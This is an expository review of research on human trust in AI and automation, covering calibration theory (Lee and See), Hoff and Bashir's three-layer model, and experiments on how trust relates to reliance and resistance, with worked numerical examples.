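# Trust in AI: how it forms, how it is calibrated, and whether it changes resistance and reliance

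## What trust, reliance and resistance are, and how trust could affect the other two

Psychologists, engineers and philosophers all study trust in AI. Most of this research starts from the practical problem that people reject good advice from machines and also follow bad advice. Engineers had already seen both failures with older automation. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes pilots who left the autopilot in control while it crashed their Airbus A320, and paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. The usual explanation is that the pilots trusted the automation too much and the operators trusted it too little. Whether that explanation is right depends on what trust means and how an attitude affects what people do.

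In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 short fictional patient cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. The researchers had deliberately made 11 of the recommendations wrong. The clinicians accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated their trust in it on a seven-point scale before learning whether it was right. They rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than in right ones. They accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations, or half, while 112 of the 680 right ones counted as rejected. The clinicians therefore trusted right recommendations more and accepted them more often, but Choudhury and colleagues did not test whether a clinician's lower trust in a particular recommendation led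 to its rejection, so it remains open whether trust affected the decisions.

### The four terms

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. A nurse who already knows the diagnosis does not need to trust the software that offers it, nor does a nurse who is unaffected by whether the software is right.

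Other researchers define trust as something a little closer to action. The management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, whose 1995 definition dominates work on trust between people, called it a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, note that automation researchers prefer "attitude", probably because they borrowed from theories of how people come to accept new technology. Both usages are current. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisors, contrasts a willingness to accept vulnerability with acting on advice. The distinction matters because answers about willingness will tend to match behaviour better than answers about attitudes, since willingness is closer to behaviour. One of the three questions behind the clinicians' trust score was how likely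 they were to act on the recommendation, which is an intention rather than trust by Lee and See's definition.

Trustworthiness belongs to the system. It is how far the system deserves trust, given its actual capability and conduct. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of the psychological literature, insist on keeping this apart from perceived trustworthiness, which is what people think of the system. Engineers can make a system reliable, they argue, but cannot program trust in it, because people infer trust from whatever cues they happen to notice. Conduct matters alongside capability, since a system can be highly capable and deceptive. (How well trust matches capability is the problem of calibration.)

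Reliance is behaviour, such as letting an autopilot fly a plane. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022), a paper on explainable AI, describes it as behaviour that follows from a system's advice, for example moving one's estimate towards the machine's. Reliance comes in degrees, although many experiments record only whether people accept or reject the advice.

Resistance is refusing, avoiding, discounting or opposing a system or its output, in intention or in behaviour. A person can fail to rely on a system without resisting it. In the clinicians' experiment, half of the participants had 45 seconds per case, and 50 decisions went unrecorded. Choudhury and colleagues counted these as rejections, but a nurse who runs out of time has not resisted the system. (Leaving these decisions out changes the results only slightly, with clinicians accepting 51.7% of wrong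 recommendations and rejecting 13.2% of right ones.) Resistance can also be appropriate, as when a clinician rejects a wrong diagnosis.

### From belief to behaviour

Lee and See connected these terms using a scheme from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, which shape intentions, which shape behaviour. Suppose a nurse has seen the software get four cases right and comes to believe that it is accurate with common complaints. She forms an attitude, which is her trust, from that belief and from how she feels about the software. Trust inclines her to accept the fifth recommendation, and she does so unless something intervenes.

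Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". In their account, whether a person who trusts a system intends to rely on it also depends on their workload, the effort of engaging the system, the perceived risk, and their self-confidence. For example, a nurse who is sure of her own diagnosis may overrule software that she trusts. Even when a person intends to rely on the system, obstacles such as lack of time or an error in setting it up can prevent them from doing so.

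Reliance can also affect trust. People learn what a system can do largely by using it, so a person who never relies on it gets little evidence that could raise their trust. This problem is worst for automation that carries out actions, such as a pump controller, because an operator who has switched to manual control cannot watch what the controller would have done. Lee and See infer that a small difference in initial trust can grow, because the operator with more trust uses the automation and gains trust, while the one with less takes manual control and loses it. So when trust and reliance are correlated, reliance may have produced some of the trust.

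Trust and reliance do not always match. An operator may trust a system and intend to use it, but still leave it off because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Scharowski and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Dzindolet and others in which people rated some automated decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural experiment on moral advice in which participants reported less trust in AI advisors than in human ones, yet revised their judgements about equally after hearing from either. Neither study shows people relying on something they do not trust at all, but both show a difference in trust with no matching difference in reliance. Researchers may therefore be wrong if they predict use from a questionnaire alone or infer trust from a record of use alone.

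### Cause, mediator, moderator

The sentence "trust affects reliance" can mean at least three things, and the literature often runs them together.

The claim that trust affects reliance can mean that trust causes reliance, so that raising a person's trust without changing the system or the task would make them rely on the system more. A correlation cannot establish this, because a more accurate system tends to be trusted more and also gives more advice worth following, and because reliance itself affects trust. Experiments help, but experimenters cannot set trust directly. They can instead praise the system or hide its mistakes, for example, but praise may change reliance in some way other than through trust, perhaps because participants infer from it what the experimenter expects of them.

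Or it can mean that trust is a mediator, a variable through which some quality of the system has its effect. Let X be the system's reliability and T the person's trust. Two equations describe the claim:

T = a0 + a1·X

Reliance = c0 + c1·X + c2·T

The product a1·c2 is the part of reliability's effect that passes through trust, and c1 is the part that does not. Scharowski and colleagues cite a 2020 study of people supervising swarms, by Hussein and others, as support for this pattern. The mediator claim contains the causal claim as its second half, which is harder to establish than the first. Randomly assigning people to a reliable or an unreliable system gives a sound estimate of a1. But people who trust the system may still differ in other ways from people who don't, so c2 can also include the influence of self-confidence or anything else correlated with trust.

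Finally, it can mean that trust is a moderator, a variable that changes the size or direction of some other effect. The equation for this has a product term:

Reliance = b0 + b1·X + b2·T + b3·X·T

Now let X record whether a person has seen the system make an error (1) or not (0), and let T be 0 for people low in trust and 1 for people high in trust. T might stand for a lasting disposition or for trust in this one system, a distinction that Hoff and Bashir's three-layer model draws. Suppose that seeing an error cuts acceptance by 30 percentage points among people low in trust and by 10 among people high in trust. With invented starting points of 60% and 80%, acceptance looks like this:

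| | No error seen | Error seen | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low trust (T = 0) | 60% | 30% | −30 |
| High trust (T = 1) | 80% | 70% | −10 |

Here b0 is 60, b1 is −30 and b2 is 20. The effect of an error is b1 + b3·T, which must equal −10 when T is 1, so b3 is 20. The moderator claim depends on b3. If both groups had lost 30 points, b3 would be zero, but the trusting group would still have accepted more advice before and after the error. A study that reports only this constant gap has found b2 and has no evidence that trust protects reliance against errors.

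b3 also depends on the scale used for acceptance. Suppose acceptance fell from 50% to 20% in the low-trust group and from 96% to 86% in the high-trust group. The losses are again 30 and 10 percentage points. But the odds of acceptance (the chance of accepting divided by the chance of rejecting) fall to about a quarter of their starting value in both groups, so a logistic model, which works in odds, would show almost no moderation.

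Moderation is common in this field, though trust is not always the moderator. Lee and See report a study in which a car navigation aid's errors reduced reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, where self-confidence was high, than in an unfamiliar one. *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) is a good example of trust as the moderator. In its first experiment, 238 people could consult ChatGPT while solving seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Hidden instructions made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting one at random. Participants who consulted it followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Those with more trust in AI followed the wrong answers more often (an odds ratio of 3.47) and solved fewer of the puzzles on which the assistant was wrong. But Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles. Someone who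 caught the assistant in a mistake would have followed it less and might well have reported less trust afterwards, so the same pattern could arise even if initial trust made no difference.

In comparisons between groups of people, the effect of trust can also be hard to separate from that of expertise. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), radiography students trusted AI more than qualified radiographers did, and wrong AI feedback reduced their accuracy more, by 9.6% against 4.3%. Trust may have contributed to the larger drop, but the students also knew less radiography, and expertise changes the effect of bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the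 share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A comparison of students with professionals therefore cannot isolate the effect of trust.

### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers argue that nobody can trust a machine. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense ‘Trustworthy AI’*, traces this view to decades of conceptual work on trust between people. On this view, trust is more than reliance. If a chair I rely on breaks, I am disappointed or hurt, but a friend who breaks a promise has betrayed me. Only someone who can act from good will or recognise a commitment can betray. AI systems have no such motives, so people can rely on them but cannot, strictly speaking, trust them.

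Everett and colleagues reply that this may all be correct but does not settle the psychological question, because people treat AI as something to trust anyway. They apply social rules to computers and perceive personalities in them. In one preprint that the review cites, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and unnatural to say "I trust the moon" or "I trust the number five". A ladder or a pocket calculator would have been a harder test because, unlike the moon, it performs a task for people. Even so, the reply seems sufficient for research on behaviour. Lee and See's definition does not require good will in the trusted party; they grant that automation has no intentions of its own but point out that it embodies its designers' intentions. A philosopher who dislikes the word "trust" could call the attitude "confidence" without changing any hypothesis about its effect on reliance.

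The objection is stronger in ethics. Critics warn that talking about trusting an AI can shift responsibility from the developers to the system, and Everett and colleagues take that danger seriously.

### What different kinds of study can establish

Laboratory studies that measure both trust and reliance can show whether people who trust more also rely more, but they usually don't show which affects the other. Experiments with repeated advice also show the order of events, which helps to distinguish trust that precedes reliance from trust that follows it. When experimenters randomly vary an explanation or a tone of voice, they can attribute any change in reliance to the presentation, but they need further evidence to attribute it to trust. Comparisons of human and machine advice measure resistance directly, often without showing the reason for it. Surveys mostly measure intentions rather than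 behaviour. Records of systems in use show behaviour with real consequences, though the people in them may have had little choice about using the system.

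## Theory: trust that matches what the system can do

In Lee and See's opening examples, the pilots trusted machines too much and the mill operators trusted them too little, so advice to trust machines more would have helped only the mill operators. Engineering psychologists instead aim for calibration, which means that a person trusts a system as much as its capability warrants.

The idea goes back to Bonnie Muir, who in 1987 applied theories of trust between people to machines. Lee and See cite her for the notion of calibration and for the proposal that trust in a machine grows in stages, as a person first finds it predictable, then dependable, and finally has faith in it. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) credit Muir with the view that trust begins with an accurate mental model, a picture of the system that lets the operator understand and predict its behaviour. If that is right, explaining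 how a controller works should do more to help operators trust it appropriately than praising it would.

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley classified the behaviour that trust was supposed to explain. They defined use as an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off, misuse as over-reliance, which can cause people to miss failures, and disuse as neglect of automation that could have helped. They added the term abuse for when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the people who work with it. They treated trust as one influence on use, together with mental workload and risk. They warned that these influences interact, and that individuals differ so much that it is hard to predict who will use which automation.

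Parasuraman and Riley blame much disuse on false alarms, and many false alarms on designers who ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. For example, suppose the condition is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and an alarm catches 95% of dangerous cases but also sounds in 5% of safe ones. In 100,000 checks, it will sound 95 times when there is a real danger and 4,995 times when there is none, so fewer than 2% of alarms are genuine. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm will eventually ignore a real danger, which is disuse. But the operator has judged the alarm correctly, because it is wrong nearly every time it sounds. Calibrating the operator's trust better would not help, though a different alarm threshold might.

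### Lee and See's diagram

Lee and See brought the two lines of work together in a graph. The horizontal axis is the capability of the automation, and the vertical axis is the person's trust in it. Trust is calibrated along the diagonal, where it matches capability. Overtrust lies above the diagonal, where trust exceeds capability and misuse may follow. Distrust lies below the diagonal, where trust falls short of capability and disuse may follow.

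"Distrust" here has an unusual meaning: trusting a system less than its capabilities warrant, which puts a person below the diagonal. Someone can therefore trust an excellent system a good deal and still count as distrusting it, while someone who has almost no trust in a useless system is perfectly calibrated.

The graph needs a common scale for its two axes. If trust means the percentage of answers that a person expects to be right, we can compare it with the percentage that are right. A rating of five on a seven-point scale cannot be placed above or below the diagonal until somebody decides what accuracy a five stands for. Lee and See also label the capability axis "trustworthiness", but a capable, deceptive system would then sit far to the right even though it deserves little trust.

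Calibrated trust doesn't by itself determine whether someone should rely on a system. A person who correctly expects an assistant to be right 60% of the time should still ignore it if they are right 80% of the time on their own.

### One level of trust for two tasks

Calibration can look good on average but be poor where it matters. Lee and See therefore add two properties of trust, resolution and specificity, and divide specificity into functional and temporal kinds.

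Functional specificity is the degree to which a person's trust attaches to particular functions of a system instead of to the system as a whole. Suppose an AI assistant is 95% accurate at extracting dates from contracts and 60% accurate at judging whether a clause is enforceable. A paralegal gives it equal numbers of both tasks and expects it to be right 77.5% of the time on either one. Her overall trust is calibrated, because 77.5% is the assistant's average accuracy, but she trusts it 17.5 percentage points too little on dates and 17.5 points too much on clauses.

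How much this harms her results depends on how well she does without the assistant. Suppose she is equally accurate on both tasks on her own and uses the assistant whenever she expects it to do better than she would.

| Her own accuracy | With one overall level of trust | With separate trust for each task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Does everything herself: 80% right | Uses it for dates only: 87.5% right |
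| 70% | Uses it for everything: 77.5% right | Uses it for dates only: 82.5% right |

She has the same trust in the same system in both rows, but she disuses the assistant on dates in the first and misuses it on clauses in the second. Overtrust on clauses would be worse if nine tasks in ten were dates. The assistant's average would then be 91.5%, and a paralegal who expected the same on clauses would overtrust it by 31.5 points.

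Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. Suppose the paralegal notices that the assistant is weaker on clauses, and now expects it to be right on 80% of dates and 75% of clauses. Her trust is now specific to each function, and its average is still 77.5%. But a 35-point difference in capability has produced only a 5-point difference in trust, so its resolution is low. If she is right 70% of the time herself, she would still use the assistant for everything and gain nothing from what she noticed.

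Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment. If an update made the assistant worse at dates, a paralegal whose trust had high temporal specificity would lose some of it within a few documents, while another might take months. Lee and See also include changes of circumstance, since a system may do well in one setting and badly in another. They report that training air traffic controllers on how a decision aid's reliability varied with the situation made their trust more appropriate.

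People are capable of some functional specificity. Lee and See review studies of simulated industrial plants in which a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. But those controllers were separate devices. An assistant that answers every question in the same window and the same tone gives users fewer cues for telling its functions apart, so we shouldn't assume they will make the same distinctions.

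### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See describe three kinds of information on which a person can base trust in automation. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliably it has worked so far. Process is how it operates, specifically whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the current use is one they intended.

They link these bases to research on trust between people. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, condensed a long list of reasons for trusting someone into ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability is skill in a specific domain, so someone may trust a colleague with a technical analysis but not with an important customer. Integrity means following principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Benevolence means wanting to do that person good, apart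 from any profit motive.

| Lee and See | Question about the system | Mayer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | What does it do? | Ability |
| Process | How does it work? | Integrity |
| Purpose | Why did its designers build it? | Benevolence |

The match is close for performance but loose for the other two. An algorithm can suit a task without adhering to any principle, and a designer's intention to make a pump run smoothly is very different from goodwill towards the operator. Mayer and colleagues limited their definition of trust to parties whom the trusting person perceives as acting with volition. Fike and colleagues draw the correspondence differently, matching the three factors, when applied to AI, with perceptions of competence, alignment with the user's goals or ethical standards, and legitimacy or institutional backing. Lee and See are also inconsistent about predictability,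 which they put under performance in their text but under process in one case in their table of earlier studies. The three bases seem more useful as a list of questions to ask about a system than as three separate quantities to measure.

There is some evidence that people treat these bases of trust separately. In one experiment, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and rated their trust on a scale for each basis. Changes in the plant's performance explained more of the variation in the performance ratings than in the others, and whether there was a fault most affected the process ratings.

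Mayer and colleagues explain that a perceived lack of ability, integrity or benevolence can undermine trust even when the other two are high. They give the example of an employee looking for a mentor. An able and honest manager may have no particular attachment to the employee, who would then hesitate to admit mistakes to the manager. A well-meaning manager who does not know how the company works could damage the employee's career.

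Lee and See also claim that trust resting on a single basis is fragile. An operator who trusts a pump controller only because it has never failed loses that reason at the first failure. A colleague who also knows how the controller works may see that a dirty sensor caused the failure, and go on trusting it whenever the sensor is clean. Faith in a system's purpose can be just as fragile without experience to support it. Lee and See cite work by Dzindolet and others in which people who expected automation to be perfect stopped using it once they found that it was not.

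Lee and See support the general claim with research about trust between people. Evidence from machines also supports it, though less directly. A small fault with unpredictable effects reduced operators' trust more than a large fault that always produced the same error, and people relied on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. Both results make sense if understanding a failure limits the damage it does to trust. But if a system has really become worse, trust that falls quickly is better calibrated than trust that persists because people have a good explanation for the failures.

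The three bases also changed how researchers thought about Muir's stages. When Muir later tested her ideas with Neville Moray, operators who had read a description of what the automation was for began with high faith in it, and predictability came last, the reverse of the order she had proposed. A new user often knows a system's advertised purpose long before they know its record. Lee and See conclude that trust develops in no fixed order, from whatever information a person has.

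### From trust to reliance and back

Trust leads to reliance, reliance lets a person observe the system, and what they observe changes their trust. Lee and See treat this loop as the main reason why trust is sometimes volatile and sometimes hard to shift. In earlier experiments Lee and Moray had found that trust changes gradually after a fault, with most of the effect at once and the rest spread over time. A first-order differential equation describes this kind of change, and in its simplest form it is:

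dT/dt = (P − T)/τ

T is trust, P is the performance that the operator observes, and τ is a time constant that sets how slowly trust catches up. After a sudden change in performance, 37% of the gap between P and T remains after time τ, and 5% remains after 3τ. Lee and See identify τ with temporal specificity, and the longer τ is, the longer a person acts on out-of-date trust. They report that a time-series equation of this type accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' patterns of reliance.

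An operator's trust can follow a system's performance only while the operator can observe that performance. In an invented example, two operators each expect to get 70% of pump settings right by hand, and use the automatic controller only if they expect it to do better. The controller has performed poorly, and the first operator's trust in it has fallen to 60%, while the second's stands at 75%. Engineers then repair the controller so that it gets 90% right. The first operator stays on manual control, so he does not see the improvement and his trust remains at 60%. The second uses the repaired controller, and her trust climbs towards 90%. The gap between them widens from 15 points towards 30, although neither has misread any evidence.

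Real operators do not follow the theory exactly, but Lee and Moray found that people tended towards manual control when their self-confidence was high and their trust was low. They also found that trust did not fully recover when reliability improved. Lee and See suggest that one reason may be that people find it hard to observe a controller they are not using. In another study, people trusted and used automation less if it had been unreliable at first, even after it had improved.

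Distrust is less self-perpetuating when a system gives advice than when it acts on its own. A radiologist who ignores a program's suggestion still sees it, and if a biopsy later settles the diagnosis, she learns whether the program was right. If no one ever finds out the right answer, she learns much less from seeing the suggestion. Operators of automation that acts on its own can sometimes overcome their distrust by experimenting, and Lee and See note that people do knowingly accept worse results for a while to learn how a system behaves. Hearsay can also reduce distrust, whether or not it is accurate. In one study, people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but a rumour that false alarms were rarer than they really were counteracted the effect.

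Overtrust can also persist, even though relying on a system gives people the chance to see its failures, which should correct excessive trust. Operators watch highly trusted automation less often, so they can miss occasional faults and trust it still more. Lee and See describe a flight simulation in which participants monitored an automated engine display while doing other tasks. Having them do the monitoring manually for ten minutes substantially improved their detection of later failures.

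*To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, a paper on human oversight of AI, draws on this part of the theory to warn that human monitoring is not an independent safeguard. Operators judge a system's reliability partly from its own behaviour and feedback, so the system helps produce the evidence they use.

Lee and See advise designing for appropriate trust instead of greater trust. They recommend showing operators the system's past performance and how it varied with the situation, and revealing intermediate results in a form people can follow. They also suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be better if people can judge it more accurately.

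### Responsivity as an alternative

In 2023 John Lee himself, writing with Erin Chiou, argued that calibration was too narrow a goal. They proposed that designers should support a continuing process of trusting by making automation responsive to the people who work with it. Chiou and Jessica Lee develop this idea in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, where they define responsivity as the ability to anticipate and give useful responses in varied situations within a particular set of goals.

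They object that research on calibration mostly assumes supervisory control, in which a person watches a capable machine and has to notice when it goes wrong. In that job, it makes sense to improve the information the machine gives its supervisor. But in complex work the task is often ill-defined, and people must act although much remains unknown. More information can tire them and tempt them to hand both the work and the sense of responsibility to the machine. An AI system that answers quickly and correctly can also interrupt someone at a bad moment, and knowing its exact accuracy would not help that person.

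A defender of calibration can accommodate part of this criticism. Lee and See define trust in terms of whether a system will help a person reach their goals, and a system that interrupts a surgeon at the wrong moment is less able to help. Some of what Chiou and Jessica Lee ask for would also improve calibration directly. They want a machine to tell its user in good time when it lacks the resources to do a task properly, which would let the user lower her trust for that task.

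Calibration still matters when a system is responsive. One of Chiou and Jessica Lee's five working criteria is that the machine should put shared goals, such as a commander's, ahead of the goals of the person it works with when the two conflict. That person then has good reason to ask how far the system will serve her own goals, and so how much to trust it. A system that anticipates its user's wishes could also win more trust than its accuracy deserves.

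The other difficulty is that no instrument for assessing responsivity yet exists, as Chiou and Jessica Lee acknowledge. They have grouped 15 items into the five criteria and are checking them against the literature, and they plan to test the resulting rubric with human participants. Until someone has done that, it is hard to say whether responsive systems produce better reliance than systems that report their own accuracy well. The relational view still identifies a real limit of calibration, because even perfectly calibrated trust does not make an unhelpful system helpful. Lee and See's design advice mostly aims to make the machine easier to judge, whereas Chiou and both her co-authors want the machine itself to adapt.

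### Decisions without a right answer

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, October 2026) raises a more radical objection. It argues that the focus on trust gets in the way of alignment in both directions, which roughly means that people and AI systems should work out together what a decision involves. Benk and Sokol imagine a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail, with a thunderstorm coming. A decision tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The tool's recommendation was correct and the hiker trusted it, but we can't judge from either fact whether the hiker decided well.

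Benk and Sokol base their argument on a distinction from decision theory. In a small-world problem, the possible states and their consequences are known, even if some probabilities have yet to be learned. In a large-world problem, people cannot list all the states or consequences, and may not be sure of their goals. They argue that calibration belongs to small worlds because it presupposes that someone can say which outputs are correct, that the standard for judging the system does not change, and that the options and objectives are fixed before the person consults the system. Trusting a tool is also only one way of dealing with uncertainty. The hiker could have waited for the fog to clear, turned back, or asked someone more experienced. An experiment that records only whether people accept a recommendation leaves out these alternatives.

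The hiker is not the best example for their purpose, because Lee and See's theory can describe what went wrong. The tool was good at comparing distances, but the hiker's goal was to get home safely. The hiker treated trust in one function as trust in another, which is a failure of functional specificity, and may have used the tool for a purpose its designers didn't intend. A defender of the theory can add that anyone who considers consulting a tool must form some view of what it is good for, and that this view can be more or less accurate. Benk and Sokol themselves treat calibration as a judgement about whether to delegate the choice of path, one level above the choice itself.

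It is harder to tell whether trust matches what a system can do when there is no clear right answer. Suppose someone asks an AI system whether to leave a secure job for a riskier one, and the conversation changes what they want from work. We could judge the advice by the goals they had beforehand or by the goals they hold a year later. We may reach opposite conclusions, and Lee and See's diagram offers no way to choose between them. In 2024 the computer scientist Ziyang Guo and colleagues used statistical decision theory to define reliance more rigorously, assuming known utilities and an optimal benchmark. Benk and Sokol reply that such a framework works only once the decision problem has been settled, which seems right.

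Their alternative is to judge a decision by how well it represented the person's goals and whether the person chose a suitable strategy, but they give no method for scoring either, and they concede that most people will find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success. They do not reject calibration for well-specified problems, so it remains a reasonable standard for experiments in which the researchers know the right answer. The person with the career decision can still use calibration for parts of the problem, such as whether the system has its salary figures right, but not for deciding which job to take.

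## Theory drawn from experiments: Hoff and Bashir's three-layer model

Lee and See told designers to aim for trust that matches a system's capability. Their theory is less useful for explaining why two people trust the same machine to different degrees, or why one person trusts it more in the morning than in the evening. Hoff and Bashir (2015) addressed that problem in *Trust in automation: Integrating empirical evidence on factors that influence trust*. They reviewed a decade of experiments and sorted the sources of variation in trust into three layers: dispositional, situational and learned. In their model, these layers together shape how far a person relies on a system.

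### The experiments behind the model

Hoff and Bashir reviewed research from January 2002 to June 2013. They accepted a paper only if it reported an experiment in which people interacted with an automated system to achieve a goal. The experiment also had to measure how trust, or a behaviour related to trust, varied with something else. That left 101 papers containing 127 studies.

These rules exclude surveys of people who have never used a system and records of operators at work. They also exclude the older experiments with simulated plants by Muir, Lee and Moray, which fall before the period, though Lee and See had already covered them. The period ends more than nine years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so nobody in the 127 studies used a modern language model.

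Because of the clause about behaviour, an experimenter who recorded only whether people followed an aid's advice, and called this trust, could contribute a "factor that influences trust". Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, gives five examples of work that ignores the difference between trusting a system and acting on its advice, four of them published between 2009 and 2012, within the period Hoff and Bashir reviewed. Some of the factors in the model may therefore influence reliance without influencing trust.

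### The three layers

| Layer | Sources of variation |
|---|---|
| Dispositional | Culture, age, gender, personality |
| Situational, external | Workload, risk, task difficulty, organisational setting |
| Situational, internal | Self-confidence, expertise, mood, attention |
| Initial learned | The system's reputation, experience with similar systems |
| Dynamic learned | The system's performance, and design features such as appearance, transparency and manner of communication |

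Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, whatever the system or situation. Goroza and Miller (2025) summarise its four sources as culture, age, gender and personality. On culture, experimenters in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey found significant differences in people's trust in automation. Kaplan and others found in a meta-analysis that gender was one of the stronger human predictors of trust in AI. To study personality, Merritt and others had people search images of luggage for weapons with the help of an automated scanner. When the scanner's performance was hard to judge, people who were generally more inclined to trust machines trusted it more.

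The evidence on age shows how hard it is to separate disposition from other influences on trust. Pak et al. (2016), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, compared young adults, older adults and military personnel across several kinds of consumer technology. Each group's trust depended partly on the automation's purpose and reliability. They add that Hoff and Bashir's model covers the domain of use only implicitly. If older people trust automation more than younger people in one domain and less in another, then age has no single effect on dispositional trust, which is supposed to hold across systems.

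Situational trust depends on the task, the setting and the person's current state. Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn (2016), in *In Automation We Trust?*, gave 126 people conflicting suggestions from an automated aid and a human one. Higher workload lowered trust in the automated aid, and higher perceived risk raised trust in the human. Other studies disagree about the effect of risk. In a study by Perkins and others, people trusted a route planner less when the hazards were burning buildings and riots than when they were traffic jams. Lyons and Stokes, whose work Pearson's study extended, found that people leading a simulated military convoy were more likely to follow an automated aid than a human one when the convoy was most exposed to attack. Some of the disagreement may come from measurement, since Patton cites Lyons and Stokes among researchers who blur trust and dependence. Either way, a designer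 can't predict from a list of factors that includes "risk" whether risk will raise or lower trust.

Mood belongs to the internal half of this layer. In *More Than a Feeling* (2021), Miller, Kraus and colleagues at Ulm University had a humanoid household robot approach each participant twice. People with a greater propensity to trust automation felt less anxious about the robot, and in the researchers' analysis, anxiety mediated the link between that propensity and initial trust. This suggests that the layers can form a chain, in which a lasting disposition affects a passing state, and that state affects trust in a particular robot.

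Learned trust rests on what a person knows about the system itself. Its initial part comes from what they have heard about the system, such as the rumour about false alarms that Lee and See describe, and from their experience with similar systems. The dynamic part changes during use.

An experiment with 21 people shows the two parts. Yu, Conway and colleagues (2017), in *User Trust Dynamics*, asked participants to inspect drinking glasses with the help of four simulated quality monitors, which were right 100%, 90%, 80% or 70% of the time. Participants rated their trust after each of 30 glasses. They knew nothing in advance to distinguish the three imperfect monitors, and their trust in each began at about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, then diverged. By the last five glasses, average trust in the four monitors correlated almost perfectly with their accuracy (0.9996), though a correlation across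 only four averages can easily be high.

McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, explain that in Hoff and Bashir's three-layer model, design features such as appearance and communication style matter only to the extent that people think they affect how the system performs. Kaplan and others found that human-like features, human-centred language and perceived transparency all predict trust in AI. That fits the model if people think a fluent, human-like system is more capable, but not if they simply like it more.

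### One clerk and one assistant

Ana, a hypothetical accounts clerk, is about to get an AI assistant that reads suppliers' invoices and marks each one as safe to pay or in need of a check. We can express her trust as the share of invoices she expects the assistant to judge correctly. Her dispositional trust is what she expects of new office software in general, which is that it gets about 70% of things right.

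Then a colleague at another branch tells her that the assistant catches duplicates that people miss, and her estimate rises to 80%. She remembers an old scanner that confused ones with sevens, and lowers her estimate to 75%. She has not yet used the assistant, so 75% is her initial learned trust, which still partly reflects her disposition.

She starts on a quiet Tuesday, with time to check every invoice herself. The assistant judges the first 40 correctly, and her trust rises to 88% because she now has evidence about its performance. At the end of the month she has 300 invoices to clear by six o'clock. If she is like Pearson's participants, the extra workload makes her trust the assistant somewhat less. But she has no time to check its answers, so she approves most of them unread. She now relies on it much more, even though she trusts it a little less. Research by Biros and others suggests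 that people with a heavier workload may be more likely to use a system even if they do not trust it.

The following week the assistant passes an invoice that Ana paid five days earlier, with the same number and amount. She would have caught the duplicate at a glance, and Madhavan and others found that people lose more trust in automation when it fails on easy tasks than on difficult ones. Ana's estimate drops to 60%, at least for duplicates.

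She might have lost less trust if someone had told her on the first day that the assistant cannot see the previous week's payments. Kraus, Scholz and colleagues (2019), in *The More You Know*, tested the effect of similar advance information in a driving simulator. Trust in the automated car rose over the first minutes of use, fell after a malfunction and then recovered. Drivers who had received more transparent information about the system beforehand did not show this temporary fall.

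### When trust makes more difference to reliance

Besides sorting the influences on trust, Hoff and Bashir identify conditions that change how closely trust is related to reliance. There are four: how complex the system is, how novel the situation is, how well the person can compare the machine's performance with their own, and how free they are to choose. In these claims trust is the cause, reliance is the effect and the condition is a moderator. (In Shaw and Nave's experiment with ChatGPT, by contrast, trust was the moderator.)

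Freedom of choice is the easiest to work through. Let T be 0 for clerks with low trust in the assistant and 1 for clerks with high trust. Let F be 1 in a firm where clerks may use the assistant or not, and 0 in a firm that requires them to use it. The equation is

Reliance = b0 + b1·T + b2·F + b3·T·F

and with invented figures for the share of the assistant's judgements that clerks accept, the result might be:

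| | Low trust | High trust | Difference made by trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use required (F = 0) | 94% | 97% | 3 points |
| Use optional (F = 1) | 40% | 80% | 40 points |

Here b1 is 3 and b3 is 37. A researcher who studied only the firm with compulsory use would find almost no relationship between trust and reliance. The clerks' trust could still matter to them, because those with little trust might accept the assistant's answer and then redo the work by hand, which a log of accepted answers would not show. Anyone comparing studies of trust therefore needs to know how much choice the participants had.

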